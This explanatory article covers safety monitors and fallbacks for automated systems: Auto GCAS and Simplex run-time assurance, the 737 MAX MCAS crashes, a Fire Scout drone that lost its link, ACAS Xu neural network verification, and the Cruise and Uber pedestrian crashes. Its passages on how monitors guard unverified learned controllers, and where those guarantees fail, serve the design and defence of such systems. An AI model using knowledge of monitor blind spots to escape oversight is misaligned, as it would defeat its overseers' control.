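Auto GCAS relies only on its map to determine where the ground is. If a radio mast, a power line or a crane is missing from the map, the program will treat a path through it as clear, and no forward-looking sensor will correct the mistake. A coarse map can also smooth out a narrow ridge, which is why the requirements specify the resolution and accuracy of the terrain data. The designers also made the system inactive in some situations. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

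### A simple program that guards a complex one

Auto GCAS is a run-time monitor, a separate, simpler program that watches the main controller and overrides it when a safety condition is about to fail. Here the main controller is the pilot, but it could also be software that nobody fully understands. The American computer scientist Lui Sha described this general design, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the system as long as a simple, well-tested controller could still recover it. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controls had a back-up based on those of the older 747.

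Engineers have to define that region carefully, because a system can satisfy the safety rule now and still be unable to avoid breaking it later. Hobbs and colleagues imagine a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no brakes can stop it in time. They therefore separate the states that satisfy the safety rule now from the smaller set of safe states, from which the system can keep satisfying it.

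The switching condition depends on where the complex controller's command would take the system in one step. If *x* is the system's present state and *u* is the command, the resulting state is *F*(*x*, *u*). The monitor calculates *F*(*x*, *u*) and then simulates the back-up controller from there. If the simulated path breaks no rule and ends somewhere the system can remain safely, such as at rest, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise it uses the back-up's command.

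Suppose a warehouse cart can speed up or brake at 1 metre per second squared, and its monitor checks every tenth of a second (all illustrative numbers). The cart is 2.3 metres from a wall, moving at 2 metres per second, and the complex controller wants to accelerate. One step later the cart would be 2.095 metres from the wall at 2.1 metres per second, and stopping from that speed takes

*v*²/2*a* = 2.1²/2 = 2.205 metres

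The monitor rejects the command and brakes. The cart needs 2 metres to stop from its present speed, so it stops 30 centimetres short of the wall.

This rule supports a safety proof that doesn't depend on the complex controller. The proof assumes that the system starts in a state from which the back-up works. Any command the monitor accepts leads to another such state. If the monitor rejects a command, the back-up still works from the present state, because the previous check established that. By induction, the system stays safe for as long as it runs, even if the complex controller produces random numbers.

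The back-up can even be an unverified program, possibly a neural network. In designs that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the program proposes escape paths and the monitor checks each one. If the program fails to find a new path, the system follows the last one that passed.

But the proof depends on the model, and the authors say the guarantee is invalid when the real system differs significantly from it. An icy floor would at least double the cart's stopping distance, and the monitor would keep approving commands after which the brakes could not stop the cart in time. Designers can simulate a range of possible outcomes, but a range wide enough to include ice will also make the cart brake early on a dry floor. The monitor also needs accurate data about the system's current state. Hakuto-R's software did not have the correct altitude, and a monitor using the same altitude would have approved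 the same descent.

The proof also doesn't show that the complex controller is any good. A bad controller may keep reaching the boundary, so that the back-up does most of the driving. A car can also avoid every collision without ever reaching its destination. Monitors usually check for collisions and for leaving the road, as *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. That paper instead evaluates whether a high-level command still leaves the vehicle able to pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

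Several monitors on one machine can also conflict. A drone that is about to hit the ground and about to leave its permitted area may have to choose which rule to break. One design that Hobbs and colleagues discuss deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, so the drone may leave the permitted area to avoid the ground. A single integrated monitor could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both rules, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

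### Controllers trained in simulation

This design is attractive today mainly because engineers can use it with learned controllers, which they train on examples or in simulation instead of writing rules by hand. On 23 February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that it and the US Air Force Test Pilot School had flown a learned controller that evaded missiles, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin's tactical AI*. The controller had learned largely in simulation, and it flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, with people on board. In another programme, learned controllers used live infrared data to direct the same aircraft to intercept a target, according to Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades*.

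Commercial aviation requires certain failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Test flights can't show that a large neural network meets this standard, and Hobbs and colleagues say that such networks are often too complex for a rigorous proof. With a monitor, engineers can concentrate on verifying the back-up manoeuvre and the switch to it. The monitor needs an accurate model of a roll and a pull-up, which test pilots can fly hundreds of times, but not of everything the network might do. Developers can retrain the network without verifying the monitor again.

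The authors still want some evidence that the main controller is safe by itself. A monitor protects only against the dangers its designers built it to handle, and one that prevents ground collisions would not stop a network from attacking the wrong aircraft.

### MCAS, which kept acting on a faulty sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner also had software that could override its pilots, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it because the airliner's larger engines changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that angle became too large in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

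On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure and 157 people died. Ethiopia's investigators reported that the aircraft's left sensor had jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15.

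| | Auto GCAS | MCAS before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Navigation data and a terrain map, with checks for failed subsystems | One angle-of-attack sensor, with no comparison to the other |
| Authority | A roll to wings level and a 5 g pull | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement per activation |
| Repetition | Stops once the jet will clear the ground | Could restart five seconds after the pilots corrected it, with no overall limit |
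| Pilot override | Pilots can interrupt it or switch it off, and train with it | Pilots could trim against it or cut the motor's power, but their manuals didn't describe it |

Auto GCAS has more authority at any one moment, since a 5 g pull is far more violent than anything MCAS did. But successive MCAS activations could add up. If the pilots reversed only 1.5 degrees (an illustrative figure) of each 2.5-degree movement, four activations would leave the stabiliser 4 degrees further nose-down.

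MCAS also couldn't detect whether its action had worked. When Auto GCAS pulls a jet out of a dive, the predicted path rises above the terrain and the trigger condition ends. Pushing the airliner's nose down couldn't correct a broken sensor, so the measured angle stayed too high and MCAS acted again. Auto GCAS predicts the outcome of its manoeuvre before starting it, whereas MCAS didn't check whether the aircraft was high enough to lower its nose safely.

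MCAS was also harder for pilots to stop than it looks from the table. Pulling back on the control column, the natural reaction, didn't stop it. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the stabiliser motor but then couldn't move the stabiliser by hand at their speed. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing had assumed that crews would recognise an unwanted activation and correct it quickly, but it hadn't allowed enough for the several other warnings that the same faulty sensor set off.

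The redesign that US regulators approved in 2020 compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also lets MCAS activate only once each time the angle becomes too high, and limits the movement so that the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. As Schiaparelli's designers found, software can't tell from two sensors alone which one is wrong. But MCAS can safely do nothing when the sensors disagree, because a 737 MAX can finish its flight without it, whereas Schiaparelli could not land without its radar.

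## Fire Scout, the unmanned helicopter that flew on after losing its link (2010)

An Auto GCAS recovery lasts a few seconds, but an unmanned aircraft that loses its radio link may have to fly on its automatic fallback for minutes or hours. On 2 August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link and failed to start its fallback. The Fire Scout weighs up to 3,150 pounds, about as much as a family car, according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*.

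The helicopter was on a test flight from the naval air station at Patuxent River, Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reports that the operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes after takeoff. A Navy spokesman said that its program should have made it return to the airfield at once and land. Instead, it flew about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and crossed the outer ring of the restricted airspace around Washington, according to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*.

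CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that the helicopter was about 40 miles from Washington and out of contact for about 20 minutes. Security Magazine's *When Drones Go Crazy!* (2010) gives the time without contact as half an hour. If it was 20 minutes, the helicopter averaged 69 mph and could have reached Washington in another 35 minutes.

Admiral James Winnefeld, who headed the military command that defended US airspace, was watching from the operations centre. He later described the choices in CBS News' *Errant Drone near D.C. almost Shot Down*: let the helicopter fly over the capital, hope it ran out of fuel above a farmer's field, or shoot it down, preferably not over a populated area. F-16s were about to take off when the operators switched to a second ground control station, restored the link and ordered the helicopter to land. Nobody reported a conflict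 with other aircraft.

### A command at the wrong moment

The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedures. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on reporting by Aviation Week, reports that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine. The helicopter abandoned the routine and continued on course.

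An invented program shows how this could happen. Suppose it starts the fallback after ten seconds of silence and cancels it whenever a command arrives, since a command is evidence that the link works. If cancelling also switches off the timer and the link goes silent again after a late command, the fallback will not start and the aircraft will stay on its old heading. The program should restart the timer instead.

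Timing errors are hard to find by testing. If the flaw affects only one link loss in a hundred (an illustrative figure), a hundred tests at random moments have a 37 percent chance of missing it. The Navy said that the aircraft had flown about 1,000 hours without a similar incident, but this flaw could appear only when the link failed, so the number of link losses would have been more informative than the number of hours.

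The Fire Scout's designers, unlike Schiaparelli's, had foreseen the loss of the link and chosen a reasonable response, but the program did not carry it out. In terms of CERNA's question, this was a failure of reliability.

The Navy grounded its six Fire Scouts, wrote a software correction and restricted how they could operate. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2010), which covers the programme up to the end of that year, lists "command override capability" among the helicopter's features and describes plans for another software version to correct deficiencies found in flight testing. The report doesn't mention the August flight.

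The Fire Scout continued to have trouble with its link. In 2011, the Pentagon's chief tester reported that more than half of its missions from a warship were incomplete, largely because of communications, though Navy managers rejected much of the review, according to Breaking Defense (2011). The tester's office, DOT&E, later found that a successor, the MQ-8C, needed no lost-link recoveries during operational testing. That is good evidence that the radio link was reliable, but it also means the trial did not test how the aircraft behaves when the link is lost.

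### Five fallbacks and what they need to know

Designers of unmanned aircraft mostly choose from five fallbacks, and often combine them.

| Fallback | Knowledge it relies on | A case where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the filed route | Its own position, fuel, and whether the route is still open | Firefighting aircraft have moved into the area since takeoff |
| Circle and wait | Fuel, wind, terrain and nearby traffic | A hill blocks the signal at that spot, so the link won't return |
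| Return to base | Home position, terrain on the way, fuel and wind | The base is a ship that has sailed on |
| Land at a chosen site | The site's position, its surface and who is on it | A crowd has gathered there |
| End the flight, for example by parachute | What lies below and how far the wind will carry the aircraft | The aircraft is over a town, or the link would have returned in a minute |

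A return to base can fail because of wind alone. If a drone flies at speed *v* through the air and a tailwind *w* helps it on the way out, a trip of distance *d* and back takes

*t* = *d*/(*v* + *w*) + *d*/(*v* − *w*)

Suppose the drone flies at 20 metres per second and has 40 minutes of battery. In still air, it can fly 20 kilometres out and back in 33 minutes. With a 10-metre-per-second tailwind, the outward leg takes 11 minutes, but the return against the wind would take 33, so the battery runs out 2.7 kilometres short of home. The drone therefore needs to estimate the wind and start back earlier, or have a closer place to land.

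Choosing a height for the return flight is also difficult. A small drone that flies straight home at its current height may hit a hill or a mast, but if it climbs first, it may enter airspace that crewed aircraft use. Its designers have to choose the height based on a map of obstacles and the air traffic they expect, since the drone may be unable to detect either.

*Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a US Federal Aviation Administration notice to air traffic controllers, lists what a lost-link procedure should include at a minimum: the route, the points where the aircraft will circle, its altitudes, how people will communicate, and where the flight will end if recovery isn't feasible. For example, an aircraft might fly to a circling point, wait there for half an hour in case the link returns, and then go to a place where a crash would do little harm.

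If a drone does not follow its lost-link procedure, someone other than its operator may have to stop it as a last resort. The Register describes an armed MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan that did not follow its procedure. A crewed US fighter shot it down before it could cross the border.

The designers of some attack drones instead program them to complete the attack if the link is jammed. For a civil aircraft, the choice of response also depends on other air traffic.

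### Why controllers prefer the expected route

When an unmanned aircraft loses its link, air traffic controllers can no longer direct it through its pilot. They can still move other aircraft out of its way, but they need to know where it will go.

At 110 knots, the helicopter would cover 7.3 nautical miles in four minutes. If it could turn in any direction and controllers had to keep other aircraft 3 nautical miles away, they would have to clear a circle with a radius of 10.3 nautical miles, or about 335 square nautical miles. If they knew it would fly straight ahead, they would need to clear only a strip of about 72 square nautical miles. Knowing the route therefore reduces the area by more than three-quarters, though this calculation ignores the time a turn takes and the aircraft's height.

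If a program chose the aircraft's path by weighing fuel, wind and weather, controllers would have to guess the path because they don't have the same data. Even a path that was better for that one aircraft could take it towards an airliner that a controller had just moved out of the way. *System Considerations*, a Navy training text, requires automatic recovery after a lost link for the sake of predictability.

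Controllers learn of a lost link from a code sent by the aircraft's transponder. The FAA's notice reserved code 7400 for this purpose, although some aircraft, such as the Global Hawk, would still send the older code for radio failure. A controller who sees the code looks up the procedure for that flight and coordinates with others to make room for the aircraft. Flightradar24 reports that Britain has since adopted 7400 too, but that the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide standards, has not officially recognised it.

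The Fire Scout signaled by code that it had lost communications, and the Navy stayed in contact with the FAA. But such a code can only refer controllers to the planned route, which the helicopter was not following.

*Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020) measured how much warning controllers need. In the simulation, controllers received the lost-link route one or four minutes after the code appeared, and the aircraft left its original course two or four minutes later. With only two minutes, controllers often hadn't entered the new route into their system before the aircraft began to manoeuvre. The researchers recommend giving controllers the route within two minutes, then allowing at least four more before any turn. By that standard, the Fire Scout's intended fallback, an immediate return, would have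 been too abrupt for busy airspace.

An earlier NASA study, *UAS Contingency Management* by Fern, Rorie and Shively, tested the fallbacks in a simulation. Twelve retired controllers handled traffic near Los Angeles with one unmanned aircraft among the airliners. They liked it best when the aircraft continued on its planned course after losing its link. They ranked a return after eight minutes second, a return after one minute third, and an emergency landing for an engine fault last.

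Controllers' performance did not match their preferences. They let aircraft come too close together an average of 0.83 times per run with the one-minute return and 0.46 times with the emergency landing, which they liked least. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with so few controllers and errors, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Fern and colleagues also point out that they never ran the traffic without the unmanned aircraft. The evidence for predictability therefore comes more from controllers' need for time and from the geometry than from measured safety.

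Designers can base lost-link routes on routes that controllers already know. In another FAA simulation, controllers rated modified versions of published instrument procedures, the standard routes for flying near airports, as effective for this purpose. Designers can also add exceptions, such as landing at a closer site when fuel is low, as long as controllers know the condition in advance and somebody can tell them when it applies.

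### Avoiding traffic with the link down

A predictable route protects only the aircraft that controllers can direct out of the way. Away from large cities and airports, small planes may carry no transponder and may not be in radio contact with anyone. Pilots there avoid collisions by watching for other aircraft and turning away from them.

ACAS Xu (Airborne Collision Avoidance System for unmanned aircraft) is meant to provide a similar ability. The remote pilot can receive the system's advice and fly the turn while the link works, but if the link is down, the aircraft has to carry out the advice itself, which requires onboard sensors and a connection to the autopilot. Leaving the planned route is justified when a collision is close and no human can act in time. The aircraft should then rejoin the route so that controllers can predict its path again.

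Its designers calculated the advice in advance and stored it in a table. A situation *s* in the table includes the distance and direction to the other aircraft, both speeds, the other's heading, the time until the two are at similar heights, and the previous advice. There are five possible actions *a*: do nothing, or make a weak or strong turn to the left or right. In simplified form, each score is

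*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *c* is the immediate cost of the action and *P* is the probability that it leads to situation *s*′. The last term assumes that the aircraft then chooses the cheapest next action *a*′. A computer works through all the situations before any flight, and on board the program only has to look up the action with the lowest score.

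Suppose a turn carries a penalty of 1 and a collision a penalty of 10,000. If flying on has a collision risk of 1 in 100,000, its average penalty is 0.1, so the aircraft shouldn't turn. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, the average penalty for flying on is 10. A turn that reduces this risk to 1 in 50,000 has an average penalty of 1.2, including the turn itself, so turning is better. Changing the two penalties changes the balance between false and missed alarms.

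The early prototype's table needed more than two gigabytes, a lot for the certified computers on aircraft. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce its scores. Each network holds about 13,300 numbers, so together they need about 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the space.

But a network only approximates the table. When turning left and turning right have nearly equal scores, a small error can reverse the advice. *DeepSafe* (2017) notes that developers test networks on a finite set of inputs and then expect them to work on untested ones. The ACAS Xu inputs vary continuously, so no set of tests can cover them all.

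### What Reluplex proved, and what came later

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, presents a program that can check whether a property holds for every input in a given range. An engineer writes down the property, such as "if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn", and Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If none exists, the property is proved for the whole range, including untested inputs.

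Most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, which are easy to check. The difficulty comes from its units, which pass on a positive number but replace a negative one with zero. Each unit therefore has two cases, so the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main limit on earlier methods.

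Reluplex first solves the weighted sums while allowing some units' outputs to be inconsistent with their inputs, then repairs those units one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only if repairs don't remove the inconsistency. It can often show that a unit's input must be positive throughout the range, which leaves only one case. If this were true of 270 of the 300 units, about a billion combinations would remain, and the solver could rule out many of them together.

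With this method, Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks ten times larger than earlier tools could handle. They proved the strong-right-turn property for one network. They also found that another property did not hold. When the two aircraft were well separated in height and a weak left turn was under way, a network was supposed to continue the turn or end the alert, but it gave different advice for some inputs. Testing could have missed those inputs. The solver ran out of time on some other questions.

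Newer tools answer many of the same questions in seconds or minutes, and the ACAS Xu networks have become a standard test for them. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which developers often use to interpret images. But the property to prove is much harder to write down for images. An engineer can define "near and approaching from the left" with a few numbers, but not "a picture that contains an aircraft".

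These proofs cover one piece of advice at a time, but an aircraft follows a series of them, and each turn changes the network's next input. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the whole sequence for the early ACAS Xu networks. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and another aircraft that flew straight, and still found situations in which the networks' advice led to a collision. So a network can satisfy the properties engineers thought to check and still fail to prevent a collision. Proving that the whole sequence is safe also requires an accurate model of how both aircraft move.

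### Rules for flying out of sight

In the United States, Part 107, the current rule for small commercial drones, generally requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight. Operators who want to fly further need individual waivers, according to the National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights*. Larger unmanned aircraft fly under certificates that contain their lost-link procedures. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations* reports that the FAA has collected data from more than 48,000 flights beyond visual range in a trial programme.

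The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace most of the waivers with general rules, but it was not yet final on 3 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the text had been under White House review since 10 July, with a deadline of 7 December. The proposal, published in August 2025, covers drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds and flying up to 400 feet above the ground. It would shift much of the responsibility from individual pilots to the organisations that run the flights.

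In the European Union, most flights beyond visual range need an authorisation based on a risk assessment, which must cover loss of the link. For some lower-risk routes over ground they control, operators can file a declaration instead, but the drone must have a means of ending the flight that is independent of its autopilot. EU product rules also require several classes of drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or, failing that, to end the flight with less danger to others. Designers can choose whether the drone circles, returns or lands.

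Part 108 would also require drones to give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. A drone with a receiver and an avoidance program on board could still do this after losing its link. If it depends on a ground service to detect the other aircraft, it loses that information when it loses contact with its operator.

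## The Cruise robotaxi that moved after hitting a pedestrian (2023)

Unlike the Fire Scout, whose fallback never started, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco carried out its fallback as designed on the evening of 2 October 2023, and dragged an injured woman 20 feet along the street.

The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and nobody was inside. Cruise's remote assistance staff, who worked in Arizona, advised cars without driving them, and only when a car sent a request. The robotaxi therefore made its moment-to-moment decisions alone, even though its link to the staff was working.

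Cruise (2024) paid for and published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical appendix by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre at Stanford's law school, cautions that the appendix is heavily redacted and that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants. Philip Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timings from the two documents into one sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He received no funding for the analysis.

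### From the crosswalk to the second stop

The times below count from the moment the robotaxi's bumper touched the woman.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | Woman enters the crosswalk; robotaxi at 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; robotaxi at 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane |
| −2.9 | A Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph; robotaxi at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead; robotaxi at 18.4 mph |
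| −0.41 | Software predicts a collision |
| −0.25 | Software commands braking and steering; robotaxi at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | First stop |
| 1.83 | Robotaxi starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | Left front wheel spins |
| 5.8 | Wheel-speed mismatch triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | Final stop |

The robotaxi and the human-driven Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove off, and the woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane first. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane, because its prediction model calculated that she would be gone before it arrived. She did leave the lane in time, but oncoming traffic then blocked her way, so she stopped in front of the Nissan, whose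 driver hit her without braking and later fled.

California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Koopman argues that by accelerating, the robotaxi gave up time it could have used if anything unexpected happened.

By then, the robotaxi had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision. But the planning software compared each path only with the robotaxi's own. It didn't check whether the Nissan might hit the woman or account for how the impact might change her path.

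The Nissan carried her on its hood and roof for about 1.7 seconds, and the robotaxi's software began to lose track of her. By the time she was lying in the robotaxi's lane, the software had detected "occupied space" there but no longer reliably identified a person. Cruise had programmed it to treat such an object as a possible pedestrian, so the car braked hard. This was a good precaution, but the car braked too late to slow by more than half a mile per hour before the impact.

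### How much time the car had

When the woman landed, the robotaxi was travelling at 8.2 metres per second and had 6.55 metres left to stop. By the warehouse cart's stopping-distance formula, it needed to decelerate at about 5.2 metres per second squared, which a car can manage on a dry road. By the time its software commanded the brakes, it had about 2.1 metres left and would have needed 17 metres per second squared, far more than its tyres could deliver.

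The software took about 0.37 seconds of the delay to predict a collision and another 0.16 to send the braking command. She landed 0.78 seconds before contact, and Exponent calculated that, because of the lag in the brakes, the software had to send the command by that moment to avoid hitting her. Any software needs some time to react, so by then the robotaxi could have made the impact milder but probably couldn't have avoided it.

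The robotaxi had a much better chance to avoid the collision earlier, when the Nissan hit the woman. It was then about 23 metres from the place where it would hit her. Even if its software had taken a second to respond, a gentle deceleration of 2 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in time. Exponent's summary claims that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. That is hard to reconcile with the speeds and times in the same document.

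A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent allows two to three seconds for a person to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, plus more than a second for braking. But some drivers would already have been slowing down. Koopman said in Axios' *Driverless cars may need to drive more like humans* (2023) that a reasonable driver who sees something very bad happen on the road slows down as a precaution.

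A program that slows for every disturbance in the next lane will raise false alarms, and drivers behind may run into a car that brakes hard for no visible reason. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, acknowledges this trade-off. But easing off for a pedestrian stranded in traffic is much less risky than an emergency stop, so designers can accept more false alarms that trigger it.

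### Why it moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software decided whether the car should stay where it was or pull over, based on what the car had hit, which side of the car had been involved and how severe the impact seemed. In this case, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, and the car would have stayed put. For a side impact, the software chose to move the car to the outermost lane and stop there.

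The software determined the side from the object's tracked position just before the impact. The car's body blocked most of the woman from its lidars, the laser sensors that measure distance. They could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

A map error also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, which should have satisfied the rule for where to stop. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the car's position and moved the car to find another.

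The car reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet, but her body held the car back, one wheel spun, and a monitor detected that the wheels' rotations no longer matched. The monitor stopped the dragging by luck, since Cruise had designed it to find faults in the car and the software never identified the person underneath.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. As with Schiaparelli, this was a failure of relevance.

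Cruise ranked the car's responses to faults mainly by how well the car could still drive. With a moderate fault, the car would pull over to the side of the road, and if it lost its main driving system completely, it would stop in its lane. This ranking makes sense for a broken sensor on an ordinary street, but it is too narrow for a collision, after which the response also has to depend on what is around and under the car.

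Leaving the traffic lane protects the car from vehicles behind it and keeps the street clear, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car or caught on it. The industry calls the state the car ends in a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the standard definition requires only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. The robotaxi had already stopped once before it began to leave the lane.

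Identifying the woman more accurately as a pedestrian would not by itself have changed the car's response. When choosing what to do after a crash, the software already treated everything other than a motor vehicle as a person. It had classified the collision as one with a vulnerable road user, but its rules still allowed the car to drive away from a side impact. Koopman suspects that Cruise wrote these rules in response to months of complaints about stalled robotaxis blocking streets, though the investigators give no such reason.

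### What a careful driver would have checked

Exponent writes that an alert driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman turns this into a requirement that the software locate every vulnerable road user nearby, including anyone who might be under the car, before the car moves again.

The robotaxi had plenty of data for such a check. It had tracked a pedestrian until she disappeared a short distance away. Its front wheel had then run over something, which activated the anti-lock brakes. A left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them.

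Even without recognising legs, a program could estimate where she might be from where she was last seen. The software last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the impact, about two seconds before the first stop. If she ran at, say, 3 metres per second, she could have covered only about 6 metres in that time. If the sensors found nobody in the visible part of that area, the space under the car was one of the few places left. A plausibility check of this kind would keep the car stationary until the missing person was found.

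The robotaxi could also have waited for a human. It contacted remote assistance but set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one of them saw the woman "flung onto hood" and could see and hear the bumps. A wait of three or four seconds would have given them a chance to keep the car still.

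But remote staff can misjudge a crash too. They first described this one as a minor collision, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash.

### The recall and what Cruise left out

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software on 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that with the update, the car would have stayed still after its first stop. Cruise estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles, though its cars had driven only a little over five million miles at the time. The report describes no change to how the software anticipates a collision in the next lane, so the update addressed the dragging but not the late braking.

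Cruise's engineers worked out within hours that the car had dragged the woman underneath it. One of them told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning, and more than 100 employees knew before the company met regulators that day. But the communications team kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting" her, and showed them a video that left out the dragging.

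In the meetings with regulators, employees played or tried to play the full video, in several cases over a poor internet connection, but didn't mention the dragging. Cruise's first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, also omitted it. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees had intended to mislead regulators, but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude.

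California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. NHTSA investigated whether the company's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The woman survived with severe injuries and reportedly received between 8 and 12 million dollars in a settlement.

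The robotaxi had kept the kind of record that CERNA recommends, and its video and sensor data showed the second movement. But the public learned of that movement from a local politician.

### Uber's test car in Tempe (2018)

Five years earlier, an automated test car had reacted too slowly for a different reason. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A trained operator was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

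According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 45 mph when it detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, more than 100 metres away. Braking at an illustrative 7 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in 29 metres, so it had ample time if its software correctly predicted her path.

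The software changed its classification of the woman several times, with labels that included "vehicle" and "other". The NTSB found that it never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the investigation, quoted in Fortune (2019).

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. This was a serious loss, because it takes several positions over time to measure a speed. If each position may be wrong by *e*, a speed calculated over *T* seconds may be wrong by up to

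2*e*/*T*

If each measured position is off by up to 10 centimetres, an illustrative figure, the speed calculated from two positions a tenth of a second apart can be wrong by 2 metres per second, which is faster than most people walk. After two seconds of tracking, the error falls to 0.1 metres per second. The software had enough data to calculate that something was moving steadily towards the car's lane, whether it was a vehicle, a bicycle or a person.

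The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, Smart Cities Dive reports. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency manoeuvre, a feature called action suppression. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the test car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software could check the hazard again, or the operator could take over.

The pause ended with only 0.2 seconds left before impact. The car was designed not to use emergency braking just to soften an unavoidable crash, so it only began to slow gradually. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

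If the car had braked at full force 1.2 seconds before the impact, at the same illustrative 7 metres per second squared and with no lag in the brakes, it would still have hit her, but at about 18 mph. Because impact energy depends on the square of the speed, it would have been less than a quarter as great. The NTSB concluded that Uber had increased the risk of testing on public roads by ruling out emergency braking for unavoidable crashes, and by switching off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

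Uber later told the NTSB that revised software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber already knew the details of the crash, so its claim is weaker evidence than a test on situations the developers hadn't seen.

### The operator as the emergency brake

Uber's design relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, but she was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

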